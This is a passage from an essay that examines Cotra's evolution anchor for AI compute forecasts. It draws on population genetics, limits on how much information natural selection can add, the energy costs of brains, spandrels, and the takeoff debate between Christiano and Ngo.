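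The method Ahuja and Schmidt describe should give a much higher bound. A person uses about 100 joules a second, so at Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, a joule of food supports 10^13 FLOP. A billion years of sunlight at Erdil's rate would then support 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Even at 10^12 FLOP/s, the lowest estimate of the brain's speed they mention, the result is 4 × 10^43 FLOP. Their bound must therefore include large further deductions, and it is only as reliable as those deductions.

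A rerun of evolution could take more energy than either estimate. Landauer's limit restricts how many operations a physical system can carry out with a given amount of energy, but simulating that system can take far more energy than the system itself used. By Lloyd and Reilly's figures, today's computers get about 10^10 operations from a joule, while making or breaking a chemical bond takes between 10^-20 and 10^-19 joules. Even with just one operation per bond, a computer would use roughly a billion times as much energy as the chemistry. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and conclude that the Earth's whole energy supply might not be enough to simulate the Earth.

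A count of physical operations is a minimum for an exact simulation. Lloyd argues in *Computational capacity of the universe* that a computer that accurately simulated the universe would need to perform at least as many operations as the universe has. An approximate simulation can need far fewer. The supercomputer simulated a day of weather with 4 × 10^16 operations, although the atmosphere has about 10^44 molecules. The computation needed to rerun evolution depends mainly on how much detail evolution needs, and an energy budget contains no information about that.

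### Computation without neurons

Living things processed information long before there were neurons. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by comparing the concentration of nutrients around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it tends to keep swimming. Otherwise it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Chemical changes to its receptor proteins store the memory of the earlier concentration. Cotra's total leaves out this kind of processing, along with everything done by plants, fungi and animals' non-neuronal cells. Even in *C. elegans*, the worm on which she based her rate, only 302 of the adult's 959 body cells are neurons.

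Landenmark and colleagues estimated how much information life could process in this broader sense, without referring to AI. They estimated that the DNA of all living things contains 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, with less than 1% of them in animals. They counted each letter that an enzyme transcribes, or copies from DNA into RNA, as one operation. An enzyme transcribes about 30 letters a second, so they calculated that the biosphere could perform about 10^39 operations per second if enzymes were transcribing all its DNA at once. This is 10^14 times Cotra's figure for neurons.

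They stress that most DNA is idle at any moment, and their maximum is far out of reach. Reaching it would require enzymes to copy every letter 30 times a second, but each enzyme covers dozens of letters and would block the next enzyme. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) adds that this would take about 10^20 watts, a thousand times the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) gives a more plausible rate of 2.5 × 10^29 operations on DNA per second. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, that would still be 2.5 × 10^45 operations, 25,000 times her total.

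Physicists who count other events get larger numbers. Lloyd and Reilly count every chemical bond that living things make or break for a biological function. They divide the energy captured by photosynthesis by the energy of a bond, which gives 10^33 to 10^35 "bio-ops" per second and 10^50 to 10^52 over the four billion years of life.

They were trying to check a much higher estimate by another physicist. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, calculates from the mass of animals' brains that all their neurons perform about 10^25 operations per second, the same as Cotra's figure. But he thinks protein fibres inside cells could also compute by a quantum effect, which would raise the maximum number of operations over the whole history of complex life to 10^60. The experiments he cites show that such fibres emit light collectively at room temperature, but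 they don't show that cells use the effect to process information.

It isn't clear that any of these events should count as a FLOP, and the choice of unit changes the total enormously. Lloyd and Reilly's estimates for a single human brain range from a few trillion operations per second, counting only the information in nerve impulses, to 10^19, counting each molecule that carries a signal across a synapse. Comparing cells with neurons therefore makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit. A human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second and its brain 10^19, so including the rest of the body multiplies the count by 10 to 1,000. The increase looks much larger if bond counts are compared with Cotra's FLOP.

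A rerun of evolution may not need this chemistry. The blogger meanderingmoose counts the work of the heart and gut equally with the brain's, and gives neurons a special role only within a lifetime, when the brain's own activity changes it. Between generations, DNA changes instead. This is a good reason to count the other organs when asking what evolution used, but it doesn't show that a developer has to simulate them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy.

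Other cellular work is harder to leave out of the estimate. An animal's cells have to build its nervous system from its genes before it can function, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that a fair test of an evolved design would include this development. They also cite Eric Baum, who argued that some progress relevant to AI came before nervous systems, in the way genomes are organised. If Baum is right, a rerun of evolution that began with the first neurons would start with that progress already made, and Cotra's total omits the computation needed to produce it.

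### A cheaper world than nature's

Shulman and Bostrom considered the computation needed to simulate environments eight years before Cotra's draft. They agreed that nature supplied evolution with a realistic world, and that simulating one down to its microscopic physics would take far too much computation. But they doubted that a copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. A developer could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving instead of quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. AI programs already worked in very simple worlds, such as mathematical proofs and game tournaments. They even thought that a good test might take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life, in which case a rerun of evolution could take less computation than simulating the neurons alone.

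They also considered avoiding the simulation by giving the evolving brains robot bodies in the real world. The robots would be expensive and would have to survive and reproduce in the wild. Worse, they could live no faster than real animals, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

The case for a purpose-built environment is persuasive as engineering, but using one weakens the anchor as an upper limit. Evolution shows that the natural world was rich enough to produce human intelligence, but not that a tournament of simple games would be. A developer who replaces the natural world with games therefore needs a reason to expect success other than the 10^41 operations performed by real animals. Much of an animal's environment also consists of other living things. Cotra suggested that copies of the same model could play the other intelligent creatures. Copies could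 stand in for rivals and mates, but less easily for the plants, parasites and bacteria that her total leaves out.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Biologists could simulate *C. elegans* with its body and a patch of soil, then reduce the detail of the soil until the simulated worm no longer behaved like a real one. If the worm still behaved normally when simulating the soil took less than 10^4 FLOP/s, the environment would at most double Cotra's nematode total. To find out how much detail evolution needs, researchers could let identical populations evolve in simulated worlds with different levels of detail and compare how well their descendants learn. If the descendants learned equally well in all of them, that would support Shulman and Bostrom, at least for simple kinds of learning. If those in the more detailed worlds kept improving after the others had stopped, the less detailed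 worlds would look inadequate, although their designers might have left out the wrong things.

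## How much of that computation took part in selection

Cotra describes the 10^21 nematodes in her calculation as the "average population size" of "our ancestors". Biologists use the word population for a group of animals that breed with one another, but the world's nematodes belong to tens of thousands of known species, and probably to many more that nobody has described. A useful mutation can spread through one species as its carriers outbreed their rivals. Animals of different species rarely exchange genes, so other nematodes have to evolve the same improvement independently or go without it.

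Humans haven't inherited any of the improvements that evolved in nematodes, because the two lineages split more than 500 million years ago. An engineer who tested 10^21 designs in a single search could copy the best one to all the others. Natural selection ran a vast number of much smaller searches, and results from one couldn't be copied to another. Only one of those searches led to humans.

These are ordinary facts of population genetics, not criticisms of Cotra, but they make it doubtful that all of the 10^41 FLOP contributed to human intelligence.

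### Drift and effective population size

Even within one species, the headcount overstates how well selection works. A better guide is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show as much genetic drift as the real one. The idealised population stays the same size, and every animal in it has the same chance of breeding. Real populations crash, and in many species a few males father most of the young. If a species has a million members for nine generations and a thousand in the tenth, its effective size over the ten generations is only about 9,900, because variants lost in the crash don't return when numbers recover. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) uses a breeding population of about 10,000 for early *Homo sapiens*.

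Selection outweighs drift only when a mutation's advantage, multiplied by the effective population size, is well above one. Suppose a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by one part in 100,000. In a population of 10,000, the product is 0.1, and the mutation is only about 10% more likely than a neutral one to spread to every member. In a population of a million, the product is 10, and the mutation is 20 times as likely to do so as a neutral one. (Both figures assume one copy of each gene per animal.) Large-brained animals tend to have small populations, so whether a slight improvement to the brain spread depended more on chance in primates than in worms.

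Kimura (1991), in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*, reviews evidence that nearly all changes in DNA and proteins spread by chance, through genetic drift, and made no difference to fitness. The theory is about molecules and doesn't imply that eyes and brains arose by accident. But if it is right, a count of the genetic differences between two species greatly overstates selection's part in separating them.

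### Counting only human ancestors

One way to leave out irrelevant computation is to count only the animals humans descend from. Suppose that 10^5 of humans' primate ancestors were alive at any time, that each had a nervous system running at 10^13 FLOP/s, and that they evolved for 2 × 10^15 seconds, or about 63 million years. The assumed rate is a hundredth of Cotra's figure for a human brain and would suit a small monkey.

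10^5 animals × 10^13 FLOP/s per animal × 2 × 10^15 seconds = 2 × 10^33 FLOP

This estimate is almost eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, but it covers only about the last tenth of the 600 million years since Cotra's starting date. Earlier ancestors were probably far more numerous. The table also includes guesses for those ancestors and for the last two million years, when human brains grew fastest.

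| Ancestors | Assumed number alive at once | Assumed FLOP/s each | Duration | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and their immediate ancestors | 10^4 | 10^15 | 2 million years | 6 × 10^32 |
| Primates | 10^5 | 10^13 | 63 million years | 2 × 10^33 |
| Earlier animals with neurons | 10^9 | 10^10 | 537 million years | 2 × 10^35 |

On these guesses, the early animals account for nearly all the computation, and the total is still almost six orders of magnitude below the anchor. The population figure should count every living animal rather than use the effective population size, because a simulation also has to run the animals that leave no descendants. If there were a hundred times as many primates as the example assumes, the computation for primates would rise to 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

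### Predators, prey and failed lineages

Counting only human ancestors underestimates the computation needed to rerun evolution, because other species helped determine which ancestors left more offspring. Predators caught the slow and the careless, parasites weakened animals with poor defences, and prey became harder to catch. A simulation of the ancestors alone would leave out much of this selection.

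This is a good reason to include other animals, but it hardly requires all 10^21 nematodes. At Cotra's rates, a primate brain running at 10^13 FLOP/s does as much computation as a billion nematodes. Adding a square kilometre of soil for each of the 10^5 primates, at the soil census's average of about three million worms per square metre, would raise the primate total to about 6 × 10^36 FLOP. That is still more than four orders of magnitude below the anchor. Apart from parasites, nematodes affect primates mostly through soil fertility, which a developer could probably represent without simulating any worm's neurons.

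Failed lineages are harder to leave out. If human intelligence took a lot of luck, every lineage that might have produced it but didn't was an attempt. Counting only the successful one would understate the computation needed, just as the price of the winning ticket understates what it usually takes to win a lottery. Leaving out the failures is fair only if most similar lineages would have succeeded or a developer could have picked the right one in advance. Still, some lineages came much closer than others, and a species with 302 neurons that stayed a millimetre long for hundreds of millions of years was a poor candidate.

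Including the side branches is therefore safer for an upper limit, but it could make an estimate too high by many orders of magnitude.

### At most one bit per generation

A count of operations measures how much computation animals' nervous systems did, whether or not it changed the next generation. Geneticists have tried to measure the change as the amount of information selection adds to a species, in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

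Suppose a breeder keeps the better half of a population in each generation and lets the survivors reproduce, without sex or new mutations, until the population is back to its original size. A variant can at best double its share of the population each generation, if all its carriers survive. A variant that starts in one animal out of 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to the whole population. Picking out one possibility in 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection adds at most one bit per generation.

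While a better variant is still spreading, the average animal leaves fewer offspring than it would if the whole population already had the variant. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, called this shortfall the substitutional load and showed that genetic information accumulates at a rate directly proportional to it. He used a load of 0.199, which means that the average animal leaves about 18% fewer offspring than it would in a fully adapted population. This gives 0.29 bits per generation, so the ten-bit variant would take about 35 generations to spread. He estimated that, at this rate, animals have gained about 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he dated to 500 million years ago.

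Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in his 2022 paper. He measures information in an animal's traits instead of its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and its descendants all have blue, the species has gained one bit. He argues that a species whose pairs have *N* offspring on average can gain no more than about log2(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit, because only two of the four can survive if the population is to stay constant. With sixteen offspring, the limit is three bits.

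Actual gains should be much smaller. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits appearing together is about one in a trillion, so he supposes that the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, even if the right variants are already present. The ten stages therefore add 40 bits in about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation.

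Yudkowsky applied the limit to mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He stressed that the one bit is for the whole gene pool, not for each animal. If he is right, a single interbreeding species of 10^21 nematodes would gain no more per generation than a species of a thousand, although simulating it would take 10^18 times as much computation.

Worden used his limit to estimate how much information selection could have put into the brain's design. He assumes about 100 million generations since brains first evolved, with a gain of at most one bit in each. He assigns a tenth of that gain to the nervous system, a share he chose "for illustration". This gives an upper limit of about 10^7 bits for the design of any animal's brain. The rapid growth of the human brain happened only in the last two million years, so he concludes that at most a few percent of its design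 is new. He thinks human brains mostly have more of the circuits that other primates have, with few new kinds. He counts the two million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. With 20-year generations there were 100,000, and a tenth of a bit in each comes to 10,000 bits.

### How sex raises the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which sexual populations gain information much faster than asexual ones. Each animal has a genome of *G* sites, each in a good or a bad state, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives.

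In a population whose genomes each have 10,000 sites set at random, the average animal has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50, and the better half averages about 5,040. Without sex, the survivors' offspring are near copies of their parents. After a few rounds, most of the population descends from a handful of good genomes, and little variation is left for selection to act on until new mutations appear. MacKay found that such a population gains up to about one bit per generation. With sex, offspring combine sites from both parents, which restores much of the variation, so selection can raise the average by a similar amount in the next generation and the one after that.

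Each variant can still at most double its share in a generation, but thousands of variants can become more common at the same time, because sex combines good ones that arose in different animals. The gain per generation grows with the square root of the genome size, *G*. Taking the human genome as about 10^8 bits, Worden calculates that MacKay's result would allow up to 10^4 bits per generation, compared with about one under his own limit.

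Worden thinks MacKay's model is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. It adds up the effects of separate sites, but a protein's shape depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. He says fitness is at least closer to a product than a sum. That change would not by itself make his limit hold, because the model keeps the better half by rank, and the animals would rank in the same order if every good site multiplied fitness by the same factor. Worden's objection is stronger when variants are useful only in combination, since sex then breaks up good combinations as well as creating them. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, which reviews the dispute over Yudkowsky's post, notes that a computer simulation did not seem to agree with Worden's limit.

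Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a more general limit that doesn't depend on adding up separate effects. They compare what would probably evolve with selection and what would probably evolve without it, and define information as the difference between the two probability distributions. If selection fixes *n* letters of a DNA sequence and leaves the rest to chance, it has added 2*n* bits, because each letter is one of four. They prove that

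information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size and *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how unequal the animals' expected numbers of offspring are. If only the better half breeds, *C* is one bit. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The older limits allowed a gain of about *C*, so the new one is higher by a factor of at least *N*.

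How close a population can get to the new limit depends on the strength of selection. Suppose a mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of spreading to the whole population. A breeder could make this certain by letting only the carrier reproduce, which adds 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6. But this also forces the mutation to spread in a single generation, so much of the cost comes from controlling how it spreads rather than whether it does. Weak selection, which only slightly improves the mutation's chances, can add up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues say Kimura and Worden arrived at much stricter limits because their models left out chance.

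Weak selection can matter even where drift seems to outweigh it. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genetic sites, each under selection too weak to overcome drift. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit of information at each site but 88 bits across all of them. If many genes each have a small effect on brain size or learning, selection can change the trait substantially even while drift largely determines what happens to each gene.

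They calculate that their limit would allow a population with an effective size of 10^4 to gain 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of the maximum a human genome can hold. They consider this "unlikely to have happened" because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in what selection favoured could have undone earlier gains.

### Bits gained and operations performed

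Nobody knows how many bits natural selection added to the human lineage. Assuming one bit a year, a round number chosen for convenience, gives 6 × 10^8 bits over 600 million years, which coincidentally equals the total in the example by Hledík and colleagues. The size of the genome limits how much a human can inherit in DNA. Cotra gives that size as 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, and Hledík and colleagues think selection probably put far less information there. The table divides the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP by each of these figures.

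| Basis of the estimate | Information (bits) | Anchor's FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's limit for brain design | 10^7 | 10^34 |
| Kimura's estimate since the Cambrian | 10^8 | 10^33 |
| One bit a year for 600 million years | 6 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Maximum capacity of the human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^31 |

The last column is so large partly because it divides the computation of all animals by the information in one lineage. Counting each nematode species' genome separately makes little difference. If a nematode lives for about 10^6 seconds, or twelve days, Cotra's total covers 10^31 nematode lives. The genome of *C. elegans* has about 10^8 letters and can hold at most 2 × 10^8 bits. Even a million species with completely different genomes of that size could hold only 2 × 10^14 bits, or one bit for every 5 × 10^16 lives. Genomes of extinct species and lost adaptations would add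 bits, but probably not enough to close much of the gap.

Most of those lives can't have added anything lasting. Many worms died by accident, and many others didn't differ from their neighbours in any heritable way that affected how many offspring they left. Selection also has to remove harmful mutations just to keep a species as it is. In the simulations by Hledík and colleagues, the cost of selection stayed above zero after a population had stopped gaining information.

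The two measures differ because neural activity is part of the computation used to test an organism. A nematode's nervous system performs about 10^10 operations in twelve days as the worm looks for food and avoids danger, but selection depends on how many offspring the worm leaves. If simulating each neuron took a thousand times as much computation, the evolution anchor would rise a thousandfold and selection would still have added the same number of bits. Plants have gained information for hundreds of millions of years, but they add nothing to Cotra's total because they have no neurons.

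A developer could save computation by using less of it to test each organism or by running fewer tests. Cotra expects smaller populations to help, since natural population sizes depend on how many animals the environment can support, not on what would be efficient for evolving intelligence. But the limit derived by Hledík and colleagues is proportional to population size, so halving the population halves both the computation and the maximum gain. Smaller populations would save computation per bit only if natural ones were far below their limit, which the nematode figures suggest they were.

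None of this shows that a developer could train an intelligent system with 10^9 operations, or any other number close to the number of bits. A code of 40 binary digits contains only 40 bits, but finding it by guesswork could take 2^40 attempts, about a trillion. With separate feedback on each digit, 40 attempts would be enough. The computation a search needs depends on the amount of information to be found, how much each test reveals, and how much computation each test requires. The bits in a genome also have no effect without a cell to interpret them.

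Cotra's genome anchor shows that testing can require a lot of computation even when a model has few parameters to learn. The model has 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one per byte of the genome, and needs roughly one trial per parameter. A typical trial runs a brain-sized model for about five years of simulated experience, which takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP/s. The median total is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design so compact a model, because they would need either to understand how the genome directs brain growth or to invent something equally effective. She also had little evidence that gradient descent could search the resulting space of designs.

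## What natural selection was selecting for

Natural selection favored traits that helped animals leave more descendants, and intelligence itself was never the target. Thinking faster can help an animal do this, but so can digesting better or resisting a virus. A mutation that would one day help a species build computers will probably disappear if it makes animals slightly worse at raising young now, because selection doesn't act on benefits in the distant future.

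Cotra's evolution anchor supposes that a transformative model needs some critical cognitive ability that evolution optimised for, such as the ability to learn from few examples. If selection on that ability was weak or intermittent, most of the anchor's 10^41 operations took place while selection favoured other traits. Forecasters usually treat this as an advantage for engineers, who can select for ability directly. But if human intelligence was partly a side effect of selection for other traits, engineers who select for it directly may leave out whatever produced it.

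### What a brain costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. The share is larger in children, and Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues calculated in 2014 that at around age five the brain uses about two-thirds as much energy as the whole body needs at rest. The body also grows most slowly at about that age, and they suggested that humans mature late partly because the growing brain and body compete for energy.

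Shulman and Bostrom note that energy use and slow maturation can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. Suppose a mutation makes an animal more intelligent, so that it finds 3% more food, but also enlarges its brain, so that it needs 4% more. Other things being equal, selection will tend to remove the mutation. Danger also reduces the benefit of learning, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to use what it learns.

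In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler asked how humans get enough energy for such large brains. A resting human uses about as much energy as expected for a mammal of its size, but the human gut is only about 60% as large as expected for a primate of the same weight. Guts also use a lot of energy. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that a richer diet let the gut shrink, which freed energy for the brain. They called this the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

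Later tests gave mixed results. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared the organs of 100 mammal species in 2011 and found that those with larger brains did not have smaller guts, though they tended to have less body fat. The team suggested that humans met the energy needs of their brains through a steadier food supply, more efficient walking, and slower growth and reproduction. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the groups' relative brain sizes differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better at a numerical learning task, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

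So larger brains do come with smaller guts in guppies, though apparently not in mammals in general. Better learning can have other drawbacks. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found in 2003 that larvae from fruit fly lines they had bred for better learning competed less well for scarce food. These experiments also show how quickly brains can change when breeders select for brain traits.

### Lineages whose brains shrank

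When the benefits of a large brain fall, selection can make it smaller. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of sheep and goats, lived on Majorca with no large predators. Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà estimated in 2004 that its brain was about half the size of similar-sized relatives' brains. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain less than a third the size of a modern human's. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, its brain had shrunk by roughly half, but it may have descended from an earlier species whose brain was already small. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites related to jellyfish, have lost all their neurons.

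Relative brain size also fell for a time in placental mammals, the group that includes humans. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues scanned skulls from the ten million years after the large dinosaurs died out, and reported in 2022 that body size had at first increased faster than brain size. Relative brain size later rose independently in several lineages, which the team attributes to fiercer competition as ecosystems filled up.

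Relative brain size is a crude guide to intelligence, since an animal with a bigger body isn't necessarily less intelligent. But for millions of years selection seems to have favoured body size over intelligence in these mammals, and Cotra's method counts their neurons towards the total for that whole period.

### Side effects and spandrels

It is easy to invent a reason why selection would have favoured any trait, including a large brain. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of doing this habitually, and called the habit adaptationism. An adaptationist divides an animal into traits, assumes that selection shaped each one for some use and, when one explanation fails, looks for another of the same kind.

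Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on round arches. Between the arches are tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels, which the mosaicists filled so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed them for the pictures. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, defined biological spandrels as necessary by-products that arise from another feature, not as adaptations for a use of their own.

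A larger brain can be a by-product of a larger body. Gould and Lewontin cite experiments on mice in which selection on body size alone also changed brain size. At the rate they give, doubling the body's weight makes the brain about 27% heavier. So where bodies and brains grow together in a series of fossils, there may have been little selection for intelligence. Gould and Lewontin accept, however, that selection explains the steeper relationship between brain and body size across the major groups of vertebrates.

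Gould and Lewontin also stress how often chance outweighs selection. A new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming established. Under Kimura's neutral theory, chance plays an even larger part in molecular change. Gould and Lewontin still regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. The style of their paper annoyed many biologists as much as its argument did. In response, Queller (1995) parodied its title and criticized its rhetoric in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*.

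Gould later applied the idea to the human mind. In *The Pattern of Life's History* he says that selection enlarged the brain for a few reasons and that most of what the brain does is probably a spandrel. His examples elsewhere include art, language, commerce and war. David Buss and his co-authors replied in *Adaptations Exaptations Spandrels* (1998) that natural selection is the only known process that can produce complex functional mechanisms. Evolutionary psychologists already agreed with much of Gould's argument, according to a letter answering him in The New York Review of Books, since the most popular view among them treated art, music, religion and science as by-products.

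Doing science is one of the abilities that would make a model transformative. If this ability is a by-product in humans, selection never acted on it directly, but engineers could select for it by testing models on it. They may find, though, that it appears only in systems that have first mastered something else, and biologists don't agree on what that was in humans.

### Whether selection maximises anything

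Cotra's comparison of engineers with natural selection treats selection as an optimiser, a process that pushes some quantity as high as it can. The obvious candidate is fitness. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which in modern notation says that

increase in mean fitness caused by selection = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

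Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation due to the separate effects of genes, which offspring inherit even when sexual reproduction breaks up their combinations. Suppose half of an asexual population leaves 1.1 offspring each and the other half 0.9. Mean fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 55% of the population, so mean fitness is 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01. This increase of 0.01 equals the variance, as the theorem requires.

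In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher's theorem describes only part of the change in average fitness. Many readers had taken it to prove that populations become steadily fitter, because variance can't be negative. But the theorem holds the environment constant, and Fisher counted the other members of the population and the other genes in the genome as part of the environment. When every animal becomes a better competitor, each one faces better competitors, which can cancel the gain. In a population of constant size, the average asexual parent leaves one surviving offspring no matter how much the species has changed.

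Natural selection can even reduce a population's average size. Gould and Lewontin describe a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation spreads quickly, but if food is limited, the extra young starve and the population is no larger than before. If the extra young attract a predator, the population may shrink, even though selection favours the mutation throughout.

Researchers still dispute whether selection maximises fitness in some other sense. Alan Grafen has tried to prove that the equations for gene frequencies correspond formally to the behaviour of an animal that chooses the best available strategy. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2016 that neither this work nor the modern reading of Fisher's theorem establishes a general principle of maximisation. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those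 conditions held when a particular trait evolved. The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2018 that it can be useful to treat an organism as an agent with a goal if its traits all serve that goal. He is much more doubtful about treating selection itself as an agent.

None of them was writing about forecasts of AI, and their dispute does not challenge Cotra's central fact, that evolution produced human intelligence. But it weakens the picture of evolution as an engineer using 10^41 operations to build one product. If selection was not maximising even fitness in general, its total computation is a poor measure of how hard it is to produce one trait on purpose.

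### The case that most of the effort was wasted

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that an engineer could produce intelligence with far less computation than evolution used. They point out that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one. An engineer could avoid this waste and set intelligence tests that gradually get harder. Cotra adds that natural tests of fitness are noisy.

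Paul Christiano made a similar argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), though his subject was how suddenly AI will improve. He argued that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so quite simple changes might have made them much better at these things. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

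The savings from a directed search are much less clear. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing between savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude. The table applies each figure to Cotra's total and to two of the totals implied by Shulman and Bostrom's inputs.

| Starting total (FLOP) | After saving 5 orders | After saving 10 orders | After saving 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 10^41 | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
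| Simple neuron model, 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Many compartments per neuron, 4 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^46 | 4 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^26 |

Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 operations in ten seconds. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce her total to about that number, so it is not credible for her total. It could make sense only for a total that starts with a very detailed simulation of each neuron, and much of the saving would then come from dropping that detail.

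A simple model from animal breeding gives a rough estimate of how much faster an engineer could make progress by selecting directly for intelligence. In this model, a trait's change per generation is proportional to the correlation between the trait and the number of offspring. Suppose differences in intelligence account for 1% of the variation in number of offspring. The correlation is then the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. A breeder who could measure intelligence perfectly, and who selected just as strongly, would raise the correlation to nearly 1 and make progress about ten times as fast.

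If selection favoured intelligence in only one generation out of 100 and had no effect on it in the others, the breeder would save another factor of 100. Together the two savings come to three orders of magnitude. Periods when selection made brains smaller would increase the saving. But the correlation alone would save five orders only if intelligence accounted for just one part in 10^10 of the variation in number of offspring. A saving of 10 orders or more would probably have to come mostly from smaller populations, tests that need less compute, or a better way of generating new designs than random mutation.

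Cotra kept her estimate partly because lowering it by several orders of magnitude would put the evolution anchor below her long-horizon anchor of 10^38 FLOP. She thought that would be odd, because the evolution anchor is meant to describe a world in which engineers' methods work less well than the long-horizon anchor assumes. This reasoning keeps her anchors consistent, but it isn't evidence about how much of the selection in evolutionary history affected intelligence.

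### Rivals as a source of problems

Selection on traits other than intelligence may have been less wasteful than it looks. When predators get faster, their prey benefit more from anticipating attacks, and when prey get more cunning, predators benefit more from planning. Each side's improvement gives the other a slightly harder problem. This is close to the graded series of tests that Shulman and Bostrom want an engineer to design, but it arose without a designer. If Bertrand and colleagues are right that mammals' brains grew as competition intensified, speed, teeth and camouflage may have helped make the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks.

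Some of these contests probably mattered much more than others. A simulation probably wouldn't need an arms race between parasites and immune systems, except perhaps to stop animals from becoming too alike. Competition within a species seems more relevant, because a rival that learns is harder to outwit than one that is only strong.

Richard Ngo argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reply to Christiano, that engineers may know what abilities they want and still fail to set up the right environments, give good feedback or make several AIs interact in the right way. He doubts that anyone who had never seen an animal learn from its culture would have predicted that cultural learning would be so valuable to chimpanzees. An engineer selecting for tool use or memory might therefore have overlooked the change that mattered most.

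Ngo considers three possible reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills. He gives 45% to Christiano's view that selection did not favour such skills directly, 40% to the possibility that they aren't very useful until other abilities are nearly human, and 15% to the possibility that they are too complex to evolve before then. To illustrate how their usefulness might rise abruptly, he notes that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of a chain of learners, from 10 to 20.

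The strength of the wasted-effort argument depends on which explanation is right. If Christiano is right, a breeder could have started selecting for culture much earlier and saved most of the time. If culture depended on other abilities, a breeder who skipped selection for memory, social skill and dexterity would have made little progress. Ngo imagines someone breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, and leans slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt as humans' was.

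Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought selectively bred monkeys would progress more smoothly, provided the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence. He also suggested dropping words such as "trying" and "dumb" and discussing only what is and isn't selected for. In those terms, culture may not have been selected for because monkeys with slightly more of it didn't have more young.

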